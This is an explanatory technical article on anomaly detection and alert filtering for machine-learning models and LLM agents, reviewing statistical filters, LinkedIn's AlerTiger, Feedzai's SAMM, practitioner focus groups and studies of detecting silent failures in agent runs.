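Features that mostly fluctuate at random make a combined score less sensitive. With 60 independent features, the 99.9% cut-off for the squared Mahalanobis distance is 99.6. Suppose steps per task are 6 standard deviations above their mean while the other 59 features behave normally. Steps add 36 points and the others add about 59, which makes about 95, so the detector misses such an hour about two times in three. A team can reduce the weight of erratic features or leave them out, but it should first find out why they are erratic, because a tool that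 has been failing on and off for weeks also produces an erratic error share.

Shares based on few cases also vary widely by chance. The shop gets 15 ratings an hour, which gives the hourly share a standard error of about 10 points. Even if the underlying satisfaction rate stays at 80%, nine or fewer customers will be satisfied in about 6% of hours, or more than once a day, so the fall to 60% is weak evidence of a problem. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents alerts based on too few ratings. The shop would need 36 ratings, or about two and a half hours' worth, for a fall from 80% to 60% to equal three standard errors.

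A minimum sample size hides failures in small groups, which may never reach it, and failures that stop records from arriving. For example, if the rating form breaks, the number of ratings drops below the minimum and the filter suppresses alerts on that feature, so the number of ratings needs its own alert limit.

### Features that mislead

Some features change for reasons unrelated to the system's health. For example, a counter of all requests since launch rises in every window. If it grows steadily through a six-week baseline, its median is the midpoint of its range and its MAD is a quarter of the range. The robust score then passes 3.5 nearly five weeks after the baseline ends, and the detector flags every window from then on. Software should instead use the increase within each window. A restart resets the counter to zero, and the software should treat the resulting large negative increase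 as missing. It should also count restarts, because discarding these values could otherwise hide a program that keeps crashing.

Traffic changes also mislead. If a campaign doubles the shop's requests, the number of failed tool calls doubles too, even if the failure rate stays at 2%. Using shares and averages per task removes this effect, but it also hides a collapse in traffic, because the failure rate can be 2% at both 100 and 1,200 requests. The request count therefore has to remain a feature.

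Faults in the logging are harder to filter, because the same records may feed both the monitor and the model. Leest and colleagues give an invented example in which an online shop uses a model to predict which customers are about to leave, and sends them discount offers. One week the number of offers rises by 22%, and the marketing team can't explain it. The true outcomes arrive a month late, so nobody can check the model's accuracy directly.

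The engineers find that recorded customer activity has dropped. There is no public holiday, and the age distribution of customers hasn't changed. A competitor's campaign would probably affect some customer groups more than others, but the drop is the same in all of them. The engineers trace the activity feature back to its source table and find a message about a new version of the recording software. The new version writes session lengths to a new field and leaves the old one empty in about 35% of events. The feature's code discards those sessions. When they rerun the calculation on data from before the change, activity and offers return to normal.

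The logging fault misleadingly suggested that customers had become less active. It also caused a real failure, because the model read the faulty records and the shop sent discounts to the wrong people. A filter that dismissed every logging fault as a measurement problem would have hidden this failure.

### Using knowledge of the system

A statistical test can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one if both move the data in the same way. In the survey's example of falling page visits, the team should wait if an advertising campaign caused the fall, retrain the model if a competitor's sale caused it, and repair the data feed if the feed is corrupted. To choose, an engineer needs records from outside the model, such as the campaign schedule, the feed's error logs and the time of its last successful update.

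Leest and colleagues sort such knowledge into recurring patterns. Ten of the 94 studies they survey measure outside conditions such as weather or time of day. One use they describe is suppressing alerts for changes already known to be harmless. Other studies trace each feature back to the tables and programs that produced it, or monitor engineers' chat channels for announcements of changes. The survey also describes how this knowledge gets lost when engineers base rules on personal judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes.

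The survey shows what researchers have tried, but it doesn't measure whether any of these patterns reduces false alarms. Leest and colleagues acknowledge this and add that simpler rules of thumb may be enough in some settings.

A calendar of known changes, such as holidays, campaigns and planned releases, is the easiest form of such knowledge to use. The software suppresses alerts at those times, but releases can also introduce new faults. When Anthropic told Claude to be less wordy in April 2026, a calendar that suppressed alerts on all features for the week would have hidden the decline in code quality along with the expected drop in length. Each entry should therefore specify the feature, the direction and expected size of the change, and an end date. An entry such as "Output length down 10–20% until Friday" would still allow an alert if length fell by half or if steps per task rose.

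### Duration, severity and share of traffic

A duration filter sends an alert only after two abnormal windows in a row. If 1% of healthy windows look abnormal by chance, and each window is independent of the last, the probability of two in a row is $0.01^2$, or 0.01%. With hourly windows, this causes a false alert about once every 14 months.

In real data, though, neighbouring hours resemble each other. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 from one hour to the next, as in the forecasting example. After one abnormal hour, the chance that the next is also abnormal is about 38%. Two abnormal hours in a row have a probability of about 0.38%, so they occur almost three times a month. The filter therefore removes about 62% of the false flags, compared with 99% if hours were independent. It helps even less with sliding windows, because neighbouring windows share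 most of their records.

The duration filter suppresses alerts for brief failures and delays them for longer ones. If the two failing windows in the monthly example are separate one-hour failures, the filter suppresses both alerts.

A severity filter passes only anomalies with high scores. Raising its limit from three spreads to five would still let through the shop's suspect hour, when steps scored +6, but the filter would almost never catch the lasting rise to 4.4 steps. A CUSUM can still catch that rise if it receives the scores before the filter removes them.

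A traffic filter suppresses alerts for faults that affect less than a minimum share of requests. Some of the data checks in the survey by Leest and colleagues alert only when more than 5% of records break a rule. The empty field in the discount case would exceed this limit at 35%. The fault that affects 2% of the shop's requests would not, even though it spoils one refund request in five. Applying the 5% limit within each type of task would reveal it. No minimum share is suitable for rare but serious harm, such as an agent that shows one customer in ten thousand somebody else's address.

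### Many features and many flags

Software that tests many features at once can require stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerable false-alarm rate by the number of features. To keep the combined rate for all 200 features at 0.1% per window, it allows each feature only 0.0005%. If deviations are normal, each feature's limit rises from 3.3 spreads to about 4.6, and false flags drop from 4.8 a day to about one every six weeks. Real features often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual rate of false flags will probably be higher.

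This correction hides moderate faults, including those that affect many features at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of the $m$ features from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{kq}{m}.$$

Benjamini–Hochberg then flags the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. If the features are independent, the expected share of false flags among all flags is at most $q$. Suppose ten of 200 features each have a p-value of 0.0004 and the rest look normal. With a total rate of 1%, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.00005 and flags none of them. With $q=1\%$, Benjamini–Hochberg flags all ten, because their p-values are below $10\times0.01/200=0.0005$.

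Another filter raises an alert only when several features are abnormal in the same window. If each of six independent features is abnormal in 1% of healthy windows, at least one is abnormal in 5.9% of windows, but two or more are abnormal in only 0.15%. Near-duplicate features weaken this filter. Steps and tool calls, for example, would almost always be abnormal in the same windows. The filter also misses faults that affect only one feature, as a few stray Thai characters would.

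Grouping anomalies reduces the number of alerts without discarding any. In hourly data, a fault that lasts five hours and disturbs six features can produce up to 30 flags, which software can merge into one alert. But the operator may miss a second fault that starts during the first if it is merged into the same alert. If tool errors start at nine o'clock and ratings collapse at eleven, the operator should get an update that names ratings as the newly affected feature.

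### Can unanimous models eliminate false alarms?

Netdata, which makes server-monitoring software, requires agreement among models instead of features. Its system trains 18 small models on each metric, such as a server's memory use. Each model is trained on six hours of data, and the six-hour windows start three hours apart, so together they cover the previous 57 hours. Each model sorts recent values into two clusters and measures how far a new value lies from the nearer one. The system flags the value only if it is at or beyond the extremes of the training data for all 18 models.

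Netdata puts the false-alarm rate at $10^{-36}$ per metric. The calculation assumes that each model is wrong 1% of the time and that the models err independently:

$$0.01^{18}=10^{-36}.$$

At one reading a second, that would be one false flag in about $3\times10^{28}$ years.

The models are not independent, because neighbouring training windows share half their data and all 18 models judge the same new value. If all 18 made exactly the same mistakes, the rate would be 1%. Netdata acknowledges that some correlation may persist and describes the $10^{-36}$ figure as "a strong theoretical bound rather than an empirical guarantee". But it isn't an upper bound, because models that tend to err together raise the rate above it.

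A weekly backup could push the false-alarm rate far above that figure. If the backup raises a metric beyond anything in the previous 57 hours, none of the 18 models has been trained on such values, so all of them can flag it every week. If the backup lasts an hour, the system would then flag one healthy hour in 168, or 0.6%. Netdata lists weekly patterns and scheduled events among the things its system doesn't handle. It also reports no confirmed random false alarms in live use, but that excludes harmless events that really are unusual.

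Requiring all 18 models to flag an anomaly also makes failures easier to miss. If each model independently detected a fault 90% of the time, all 18 would detect it together only $0.9^{18}$, or 15%, of the time. Real models are not independent and flag the same data more often than this, which increases both correct and false alarms. Netdata says its system may miss subtle anomalies and slow deterioration. The system can also stop flagging a lasting fault, because the newest model begins to learn the faulty values after about three hours, and the flagging ends once any one model classes them as normal.

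### Comparison with sister systems

If several similar systems run side by side, a change that affects all of them probably has a shared cause, such as the weather or a holiday. *Scalable SCADA-driven failure prediction for offshore wind turbines* (Vervlimmeren, Chesterman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to filter anomalies. The filter works on anomaly scores from any detector, although the study is not about AI systems.

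One study used four years of data from a wind farm with just over 20 turbines. A neural network learned the normal temperatures of each turbine's generator and gearbox, and a detector gave each signal an hourly score from −3 to +3. For each signal, a filter averaged a turbine's scores over 1, 5, 10 and 20 days and measured how far these averages were from the fleet medians. It kept the turbine's score only if this distance was above the 95th percentile for all turbines at that time.

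One version of the filter reduced the total anomaly score by 19% in the 210 days before known failures, and by 67% in an equally long healthy period on the same turbines. The total before failures was 6.3 times the healthy-period total without the filter and 15.6 times with it. Vervlimmeren and colleagues also identified 30 cases in which a single signal predicted a failure. At least 22 of these predictions were just as accurate after filtering, and the other eight had given only marginal warning before it. The results depended on the choice of threshold, and a constant one taken from healthy turbines removed every warning of one generator failure.

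These results come from 13 failures at one farm, and the filter was not quite ready for live use. The paper centres each average on the hour in question, so the 20-day average includes the ten days after it. A live version would have to wait for that data or use only past data. In a fleet of this size, the 95th percentile cutoff also lets through only one or two turbines per signal at a time, so if three generators overheated at once, the filter would discard at least one.

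The method assumes that most of the fleet is healthy at any time. That is reasonable for turbines, which usually wear out one by one. Copies of an AI system often share a model, instructions and suppliers, so they can all fail together. If the shop ran a copy of its agent in each of ten countries, comparing the copies would reveal an outdated order database in one country. But a bad model update would affect all ten, and the filter would treat the changed behaviour as normal. The shop should use the comparison to label an anomaly as local or shared, and keep comparing each copy with its own past behaviour.

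### Do filters remove the early signs of failure?

A team that tunes its filters until the alerts stop may also remove the weak signs that come before a failure. These losses compound when a team applies filters in series. If four filters each pass 90% of the signs of real failures and act independently, only 66% of those signs pass all four.

Vervlimmeren and colleagues object to severity filters because a growing number of minor anomalies can mark the gradual onset of a serious fault. Their own filter therefore averages scores over up to 20 days. It still removes far more weak signs than strong ones. The table shows how much it reduced the number of scores at each level, with positive and negative scores combined.

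| Anomaly level | Reduction before failures | Reduction in healthy periods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (±1) | 43% | 65% |
| Medium (±2) | 23% | 73% |
| Severe (±3) | 10% | 66% |

Before failures, the filter removed more than two-fifths of the weak scores but only a tenth of the severe ones. It removed a larger share of the weak scores in healthy periods, so it still favoured those that preceded failures. At least one predictive signal also remained for every failure, because several signals respond to the same damage. An AI system whose failure shows up in a single feature would not have that protection. The objection is therefore sound, although the losses were tolerable at this wind farm.

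Software can log each suppressed anomaly with the name of the filter that removed it, so that people can review it later. This works well for measuring how often a filter hides real failures. Suppose one suppressed anomaly in 50 belongs to a real failure and a reviewer reads ten random entries a week. The chance of finding at least one real failure is 18% in the first week and 87% within ten weeks. The team would learn that the filter is too strict, but usually too late to act on the failure they found.

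Counting the suppressed anomalies automatically is faster. With 4.8 false flags a day, three days should produce about 14, with a standard deviation of 3.8 if the flags are independent. If 29 arrive, the excess is almost four standard deviations, even though no single anomaly was strong enough to pass the filters. A sales campaign could cause the same rise, so a high count justifies looking through the log that day but not an urgent alert.

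## What happened when companies used this on their prediction models?

LinkedIn and Feedzai have each described a monitoring system in full, from the stored records to the report an engineer receives. Feedzai described its first system in 2019 and LinkedIn described its own in 2023, so the descriptions show what the method achieved on prediction models before LLM agents were widely used.

### How LinkedIn's AlerTiger works

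*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that had by then monitored most of LinkedIn's production models for over a year. A daily job computes the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of each model's inputs and scores. It also computes each input's coverage, the share of values that are neither missing nor a default such as zero. Unless a team changes the settings, the detector checks the mean and coverage of every input and the model's mean score. Each of these is a series with one value a day.

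The detector checks each series separately. LinkedIn's models have different numbers of inputs and are often short-lived, so a detector for combinations of inputs would have to be trained separately for each of thousands of models. LinkedIn instead trained one small neural network on about 300 series from three teams and applies it to all the others. To make the series comparable, the software rescales each history to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It uses 14 days of history for models two to four weeks old and 28 days for older ones, and it doesn't cover models in their first two weeks.

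From this history and the day of the week, the network forecasts the day's value along with a lower and an upper bound. The bounds should leave out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of values. For an observed value $x$ and an upper bound $b$, the network's training penalty is

$$\max\{\,0.975\,(x-b),\;-0.025\,(x-b)\,\}.$$

Training penalises an upper bound that is one unit too low 39 times as much as one that is one unit too high. This pushes the bound up until only about 2.5% of values exceed it. The penalties are reversed for the lower bound. The method works even if the data don't follow a bell curve.

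The forecast ignores the three most recent days, so the first four days of a fault are all compared with data from before it began. A forecast that includes faulty values soon treats them as normal, as happened with the shop's forecast of steps per task. The network also learns to set wider bounds for series that vary irregularly from week to week, because these would otherwise send their owners too many alerts.

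A trained classifier then estimates the probability of an anomaly from the distances between the observed value, the forecast and the two bounds. The system flags a day only if the value lies outside the bounds and this probability is at least 0.2. To train the classifier, model owners marked 693 abnormal stretches by eye, looking for short spikes and lasting shifts. The classifier therefore learned to recognise what looks abnormal to an engineer rather than what harms a model.

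Detected anomalies then go through three filters. An anomaly must last at least two days, and the model must handle at least 3% of its product's traffic, because teams often test new versions on a small share of requests. The anomaly must also have a severity of at least 1.3. Severity is the value's distance from the forecast divided by the gap between the forecast's upper and lower bounds. If forecast errors are normally distributed, that gap is 3.92 standard deviations, so the value must be at least about 5.1 standard deviations from the forecast. A fourth filter, which requires several statistics to be abnormal at once, is off by default so that a fault in a single input can still raise an alert.

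The owners of an affected model receive one email that shows how important the abnormal inputs are to the model and whether the change looks like a spike or a lasting shift. It includes examples of unusual values, charts of their distributions and the model's traffic. Xu and colleagues write that teams responded significantly more often after LinkedIn introduced these emails, but they give no figures.

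### A test with 18 failures

Xu and colleagues tested AlerTiger on more than 1,000 models with over 10,000 series. An interval counted as a failure if the owners had found the model's behaviour concerning or had worked on a real performance problem. Only 18 intervals met this definition. The alarm counts added to the table are approximate because they are inferred from rounded published figures and the test splits intervals longer than seven days.

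| Version | Precision | Recall | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger without filters | 0.47 | 1.00 | 18 | 20 |
| With duration and severity filters | 0.49 | 1.00 | 18 | 19 |
| With traffic filter | 0.49 | 0.94 | 17 | 18 |
| With all filters | 0.50 | 0.94 | 17 | 17 |
| Forecast bounds without classifier or filters | 0.46 | 1.00 | 18 | 21 |
| ARIMA without filters | 0.45 | 0.94 | 17 | 21 |

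Together, the filters removed about three false alarms out of 20, but they also discarded one real failure. The traffic filter discarded it, since recall stayed at 1.00 with the duration and severity filters.

These differences are too small to show that the filters work. They removed about four of 38 alarms, three of them false. Discarding four of the 38 at random would also have removed at least three false ones about a third of the time. The trained classifier prevented only about one false alarm. AlerTiger also caught only one more failure than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, and raised only one fewer false alarm.

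The perfect recall is also less certain than it looks. A detector that catches 85% of failures in the long run would still catch all 18 in about one such test in 20. The 18 include only failures that the owners knew about, and if they learned of some from AlerTiger's own alerts, the measured recall is too high.

The test supports a rough estimate of precision. Allowing for chance, between about a third and two-thirds of the alarms concerned something the owners considered a problem. AlerTiger was also clearly faster, taking 35 minutes, compared with almost an hour and a half for ARIMA and nearly nine hours for the neural network DeepAR. The speed comparison doesn't depend on the number of failures.

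The duration and severity filters removed only about one in 20 false alarms, so most must have lasted at least two days and been far outside the forecast. They were probably real changes in the data that owners considered harmless, so a stricter limit on size or duration would not reliably remove them.

The low number of false alarms is harder to explain. Bounds that leave out 5% of healthy values should produce about 500 flags a day across 10,000 series. AlerTiger's wider bounds for irregular series may explain part of the gap, but ARIMA had no such adjustment and also raised only about 21 false alarms in the entire test. The test may have included only cases that owners had reviewed, in which case precision in daily use could be quite different, but the paper doesn't describe such a selection.

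AlerTiger also did best on 863 artificial series. That is weaker evidence, because the artificial anomalies followed the same definitions of spikes and shifts as the labels in its training data.

### Two faults that AlerTiger found

In one production case, AlerTiger flagged a change in nine inputs of a model. The model's owners traced it to a redesign of LinkedIn's user interface, which had changed the format of the tracking data. For the affected members, some inputs were missing, and the model's performance had declined. The team retrained the model on the new format.

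In the other case, a team was gradually moving traffic to a new model. The live system was filling several of the model's most important inputs with defaults, so they had the same value for every member. The model therefore performed differently than it had in offline experiments, and the team paused the rollout until it had fixed the fault.

Both were silent failures. Xu and colleagues report a "significant business metric gain" after the first repair and the expected gain after the second, but give no amounts. They also don't explain how a forecast could expose the defaults in the new model. If the inputs were constant from the first day, they would never have deviated from their history. The rollout also shows a risk of the traffic filter, which suppresses a new model's alerts while it handles less than 3% of requests, when a fault would do the least harm.

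*Health Assurance* (2023), which describes the monitoring platform that AlerTiger belongs to, reports somewhat higher precision, averaging 60% across more than 250 models. LinkedIn has released AlerTiger's code, which handles only daily data so far, with an hourly version planned.

### How Feedzai's SAMM works

Fraud can take weeks to confirm, so SAMM, the system Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019) describe in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, monitors the scores that a fraud model gives to transactions. If a bot suddenly sends thousands of similar payments, the distribution of scores changes whether the model detects the attack and gives the payments high scores or misses it and gives them low ones.

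SAMM compares a target window of the latest transactions with a reference window of the transactions just before them. The target window contains half an average day's transactions and the reference window three days' worth. The difference between the two distributions of scores, $P$ and $Q$, is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

$$\text{JSD}=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

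where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that the share of high-risk scores doubles from 5% to 10%. With only two bins, high and low, the divergence is about 0.007. That sounds tiny, but in one of Feedzai's datasets the highest peak, which followed the release of a new model, was only slightly above 0.01.

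An alarm sounds when the divergence exceeds a chosen percentile of its own past values, usually the 95th. The SPEAR algorithm estimates this percentile without storing those values. It keeps a fixed number of bins and adjusts their boundaries after each transaction so that each bin still represents an equal share of the past values.

This threshold determines how often SAMM raises an alarm, but not how often the alarm is right. Even in a perfectly stable system, the divergence exceeds its 95th percentile 5% of the time, or about 11 days in a 212-day dataset. SAMM can also detect only sudden changes, because its reference window moves. A lasting shift produces a divergence only until it fills both windows, which takes about three and a half days, and a slow deterioration may never produce one. Daily cycles could also cause repeated alarms, because the target window covers half a day and the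 reference window covers whole days. Pinto and colleagues suggest comparing the same hours on different days, but didn't test this because their datasets had no such problem.

### Finding out what caused a SAMM alarm

A change in scores doesn't show which transactions caused it, so after each alarm SAMM trains a second model, made of 50 small decision trees, to tell the target window's transactions from the reference window's. This model can use every feature as well as the score. The alarm report lists the features that best separate the two windows and the 100 or so transactions that look most typical of the target window.

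The report also contains a check on this ranking. SAMM removes the top-ranked transactions from the target window step by step and recalculates the divergence. If these transactions caused the alarm, the divergence should fall much faster than when SAMM removes the same number at random.

Features that merely track time would spoil the ranking. A running transaction number, for instance, is always higher in the later window, so the second model could use it to separate the windows perfectly without learning anything about the alarm. SAMM looks for such features at the start of the data. It takes 1,000 evenly spaced transactions and measures how strongly each feature depends on their order, using a statistic that also detects curved relationships. It then shuffles the feature's values about 60 times, measuring again each time. If the dependence is stronger in the real order than in every shuffle,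 SAMM excludes the feature from the report.

SAMM uses 60 shuffles to give a 95% chance that at least one falls in the top 5% of results expected by chance. A feature unrelated to time has about a 1 in 61 chance of beating all the shuffles, so with 213 features, SAMM would exclude three or four harmless ones by accident. The loss is small unless one of them later explains an alarm.

### A hundred rated reports

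Pinto and colleagues ran SAMM on five datasets with more than 22 million transactions. Three came from different regions of a mobility company and covered 212 days. The other two came from an online merchant and covered 229 days. Nobody had recorded which periods were abnormal, so the researchers asked data scientists who worked with these datasets to rate 100 reports.

SAMM had produced 52 of the reports after alarms and 48 for quiet periods, when the divergence was close to zero. The raters didn't know which were which. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the alarm was real and how clearly they could see a pattern in the transactions. They then saw the chart of the removal check and rated their confidence again. The table shows the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in ratings at least as large as the one observed.

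| Question | All reports | Mobility company | Online merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm real? | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Is there a clear pattern? | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Is the alarm real, given the chart? | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

For the mobility company, alarm reports got higher ratings on all three questions. For the merchant, the raters could not reliably tell alarms from quiet periods until they saw the chart. Pinto and colleagues suspect this was because of their threshold, which they had lowered to the 85th percentile because they expected more anomalies at the merchant. The lower threshold suited the period after the merchant's new model went live but probably caused many false alarms before then.

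The strong result with the chart is partly circular, because SAMM computes the chart from the same divergence that triggers the alarm. In a quiet period the divergence is already near zero and can barely fall further, so raters can more or less tell from the chart which kind of report they are reading. The answers they gave before seeing the chart are better evidence.

Those answers don't give a precision either. They show that raters found alarms more convincing than the quietest moments in the data, an easier comparison than one with ordinary periods. Each report had only one rater, so the study can't show whether two experts would have agreed. Some raters said afterwards that they lacked the time to examine the transactions properly, which may explain the weak result for patterns.

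### Feedzai's later system

Feedzai's next published system monitors the model's inputs instead of its scores. The system, described in *Lightweight Automated Feature Monitoring for Data Streams* (Conde, Moreira and colleagues, 2022), also replaces the moving reference window with a fixed one, such as the months of data used to train the model, so a lasting shift stays visible until someone changes the reference.

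For each feature, the system keeps a histogram in which older transactions gradually lose weight. With a half-life of one week, a transaction counts half as much after a week and a quarter as much after two. The system can update the histogram without storing any transactions. To measure how much the feature normally fluctuates, it samples many moments from the reference period before monitoring begins and calculates how far the histogram at each moment differs from the histogram for the whole period. In live use, the feature's p-value is the share of these differences that exceed the current one.

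The system tests many features at once, so it uses a refinement of the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the $i$-th by $N+1-i$. It raises an alarm if any result is below 0.01, and it also uses the results to rank the features for the engineer. One merchant in the study had 183 features, so the smallest p-value had to be below about 1 in 18,000 to raise an alarm.

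The paper's formula requires about 180,000 sampled moments to estimate an event that happens once in 18,000 cases, and it assumes that the moments are independent. But with a half-life of one week, moments sampled a few minutes apart come from almost the same transactions. The merchant's ten-month reference period contains only about 43 separate weeks, far too few to estimate such a rare event. In practice, an alarm means that a feature has moved further than at almost any time in those ten months.

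Conde and colleagues replayed this merchant's data and found two anomalies that its team could confirm. One was a spike in card registrations, which the team had been unaware of. The system did not monitor the number of registrations, but several features that depended on it changed enough to raise an alarm. The other was a rise in missing billing ZIP codes, which the team had noticed only after months. In the replay, the system flagged the rise within a few days of its start.

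In a test on public data, the researchers changed 10% of the transaction amounts from dollars to cents for a month. The p-values for the amount and for related features, such as each card's average amount, began to fall as soon as the change started. The p-values for unrelated features changed least. The system reacted more slowly with a one-month half-life than with a one-week half-life.

The paper doesn't measure precision or recall, and leaves a test with many known anomalies to future work. The two real cases show that monitoring many inputs can reveal faults nobody had thought to check for, but not how many false alarms a team would have to investigate. Feedzai later marketed a product of this kind, Feature Investigation. The company says in its advertising that a large European bank used the product to find missing values and changed customer behaviour within a day, then repaired its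 data feed and retrained its model. The company doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

### What monitoring teams do in practice

Most companies have nothing as complete as these systems. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Leest and colleagues rated monitoring as advanced in only one of the seven groups. In four, teams monitored mainly by hand and rarely acted on the figures they tracked.

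Six of the seven groups tracked summary statistics of their models' predictions, and five tracked statistics of the models' inputs, such as the share of missing values. Four tracked the decisions based on predictions, and four tracked business results such as sales. Only two recorded statistics on the raw source data, where many faults begin.

These gaps tend to occur where responsibility passes from one team to another. Data engineers usually check the stored tables, while the model's owners check its inputs and predictions. If the predictions shift and nobody has measured the earlier steps, the owners can't tell a broken data feed from a change in customers. They also can't tell whether a problem affects the predictions when only an early step raises an alert. LinkedIn's interface redesign caused this type of fault when a change in the tracking data damaged a model further along.

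Two teams reported that more measurements also bring more false alarms. One team acted on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values for one input and a change in the predictions. Others compared customer groups. In one case, predictions shifted in every group, which suggested an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in a system that supplied the model with data.

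People still do most of the diagnosis. Five groups had no overall map of how data moved through their systems, so engineers traced faults backwards from memory. Teams asked business analysts whether a campaign or a supply problem could explain a shift, because their software didn't record such events. They often heard about failures from colleagues who noticed odd results, and one practitioner said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." At an online retailer, a faulty filter removed a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed.

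These are practitioners' own accounts. Leest and colleagues didn't examine the teams' dashboards, alert settings or incident records, so the study can't show how many alerts the teams ignored or how long a typical investigation took. At a financial-technology company in the group with advanced monitoring, a configuration change in the incoming data passed through several processing steps and caused more false positives. Tracing it took two busy weeks. The company stored every version of its configurations but had no software to match the dates of those changes with the dates of its alerts.

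## How well does it catch failures of language-model agents?

An agent's run makes a natural window, because it has a beginning, an end and usually a task the agent either completes or doesn't. Researchers can collect thousands of runs on test tasks, sort them into failed and healthy ones, and count how many of each a detector flags. These tests are much larger than LinkedIn's test with 18 failures, but their results depend heavily on what researchers count as a failure.

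### Sixteen numbers per run

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, summarised each run in 16 features describing the tokens used, the time taken, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and the model version. The researchers, most of them at IBM Research, built two test systems in which several agents work together. A stock-market assistant has three agents and nine tools, such as one that fetches a share price. A research and writing assistant has nine agents and six tools. The researchers varied the user's question, the agents' instructions and the language model so that the runs would differ.

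A run counted as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert had set for the question, if any step recorded an error, or if it called any agent or tool more than once. Of the three detectors in the table, XGBoost combines many decision trees and learns from labelled failures, while SVDD and the isolation forest learn what normal runs look like. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

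| Detector | Stock market: accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Research and writing: accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98% | 97% | 0.4% | 95% | 99% | 12% |
| SVDD | 96% | 96% | 3% | 90% | 98% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | 89% | 97% | 23% | 89% | 92% | 16% |

SVDD performs almost as well as XGBoost on the stock-market runs. Labelling failures takes a lot of work, so Pathak and colleagues consider methods like SVDD more practical. But they tuned every detector's settings on a validation set, and an operator without labelled failures could not tune SVDD the same way.

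Accuracy overstates performance here because most of the runs were anomalous. A detector that flagged every run would have been right 62% of the time on the stock-market data and 64% on the research-assistant data. In normal use, far fewer runs should fail. If 5% did, SVDD's precision would drop from 98% to about 60% on the stock-market assistant and from 88% to about 17% on the research assistant. These figures are rough because the research test contained only 49 healthy runs. SVDD flagged 12 of them, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 15% to 38%.

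The paper also gives the wrong size for the stock-market dataset. It reports 4,275 runs, but its counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The test set was 15% of the data, and the published accuracies correspond to 709 test runs, which is 15% of 4,725.

### What the labels measure

The rule against repeated calls is a bigger problem than the miscount. A question that compares two companies may need two calls to the share-price tool, and the rule would then label a correct run as anomalous. The rule also makes detection easier, because the detectors were partly recovering it from the features. The total number of steps and the number of different steps were among the most influential features. If the total exceeds the number of different steps, the run has repeated a step, which is one of the three conditions for the label.

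Many of the remaining anomalies were not silent. In 1,245 of the stock-market runs, a step had recorded an error, which ordinary software could have found without a detector. The labels did not show whether the final answer was right, although Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the answer as a kind of silent failure.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock-market runs in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Some of the missed runs were short runs in which the agents took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error, so all the runs' features stayed within the normal range. The paper calls these strong examples of silent failure. It doesn't report recall for runs of this kind alone, which would be more useful to an operator than the overall figure.

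Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well run length identifies failed runs when the label comes from the outcome instead. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.769 for the airline but 0.585 for the shop. Transcript length gave 0.740 for the airline but 0.456 for the shop, slightly worse than guessing, because failing runs there tended to have slightly shorter transcripts. A rule that flags long runs can therefore work for one group of tasks and mislead for another.

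Most of these agents failed by stopping before the task was done. Stopping early involves no repetition, so a detector built to find loops reached an AUROC of only 0.670. The best single signal came from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). It reached 0.787, but fell to 0.624 when the comparison was limited to runs without any tool error. Companies that rent a model from a provider usually can't read its activations. As in the IBM study, failures were far more common than in normal use (596 of 660 runs).

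### Adding up evidence step by step

A detector that scores each step can raise an alarm while the agent is still working. In the single-author preprint *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested such detectors, trained only on healthy runs. The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with small Qwen and Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's introduction says that 770 of the runs used real tools, but a later section says that all of them did.

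In the basic version, 43 numbers describe each step. Of these, 32 encode the step's text, four measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and the other seven record the kind of action, its duration, the length of the output and any error. For each of these three groups, a small neural network forecasts the next step from the steps so far. The monitor measures how wrong the forecast was and uses the CUSUM method to add the excess over an allowance to that group's running sum. The run's score at each step is the largest of the three sums. An average over all 43 numbers would dilute a change that affects only the four uncertainty measures.

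The threshold also comes from healthy runs. Dubey recorded each run's highest score and chose a threshold that only a set share of these scores, such as 5%, exceeded. This share is the false-alarm budget. It applies to whole runs, so it is no larger for a run with 30 steps, even though each step is another chance for a false alarm.

A running sum takes time to reach the threshold. If a failure adds 0.7 to the sum at each step and the threshold is 4, the alarm sounds at the sixth step. A run that ends three steps after the failure begins does not trigger the alarm.

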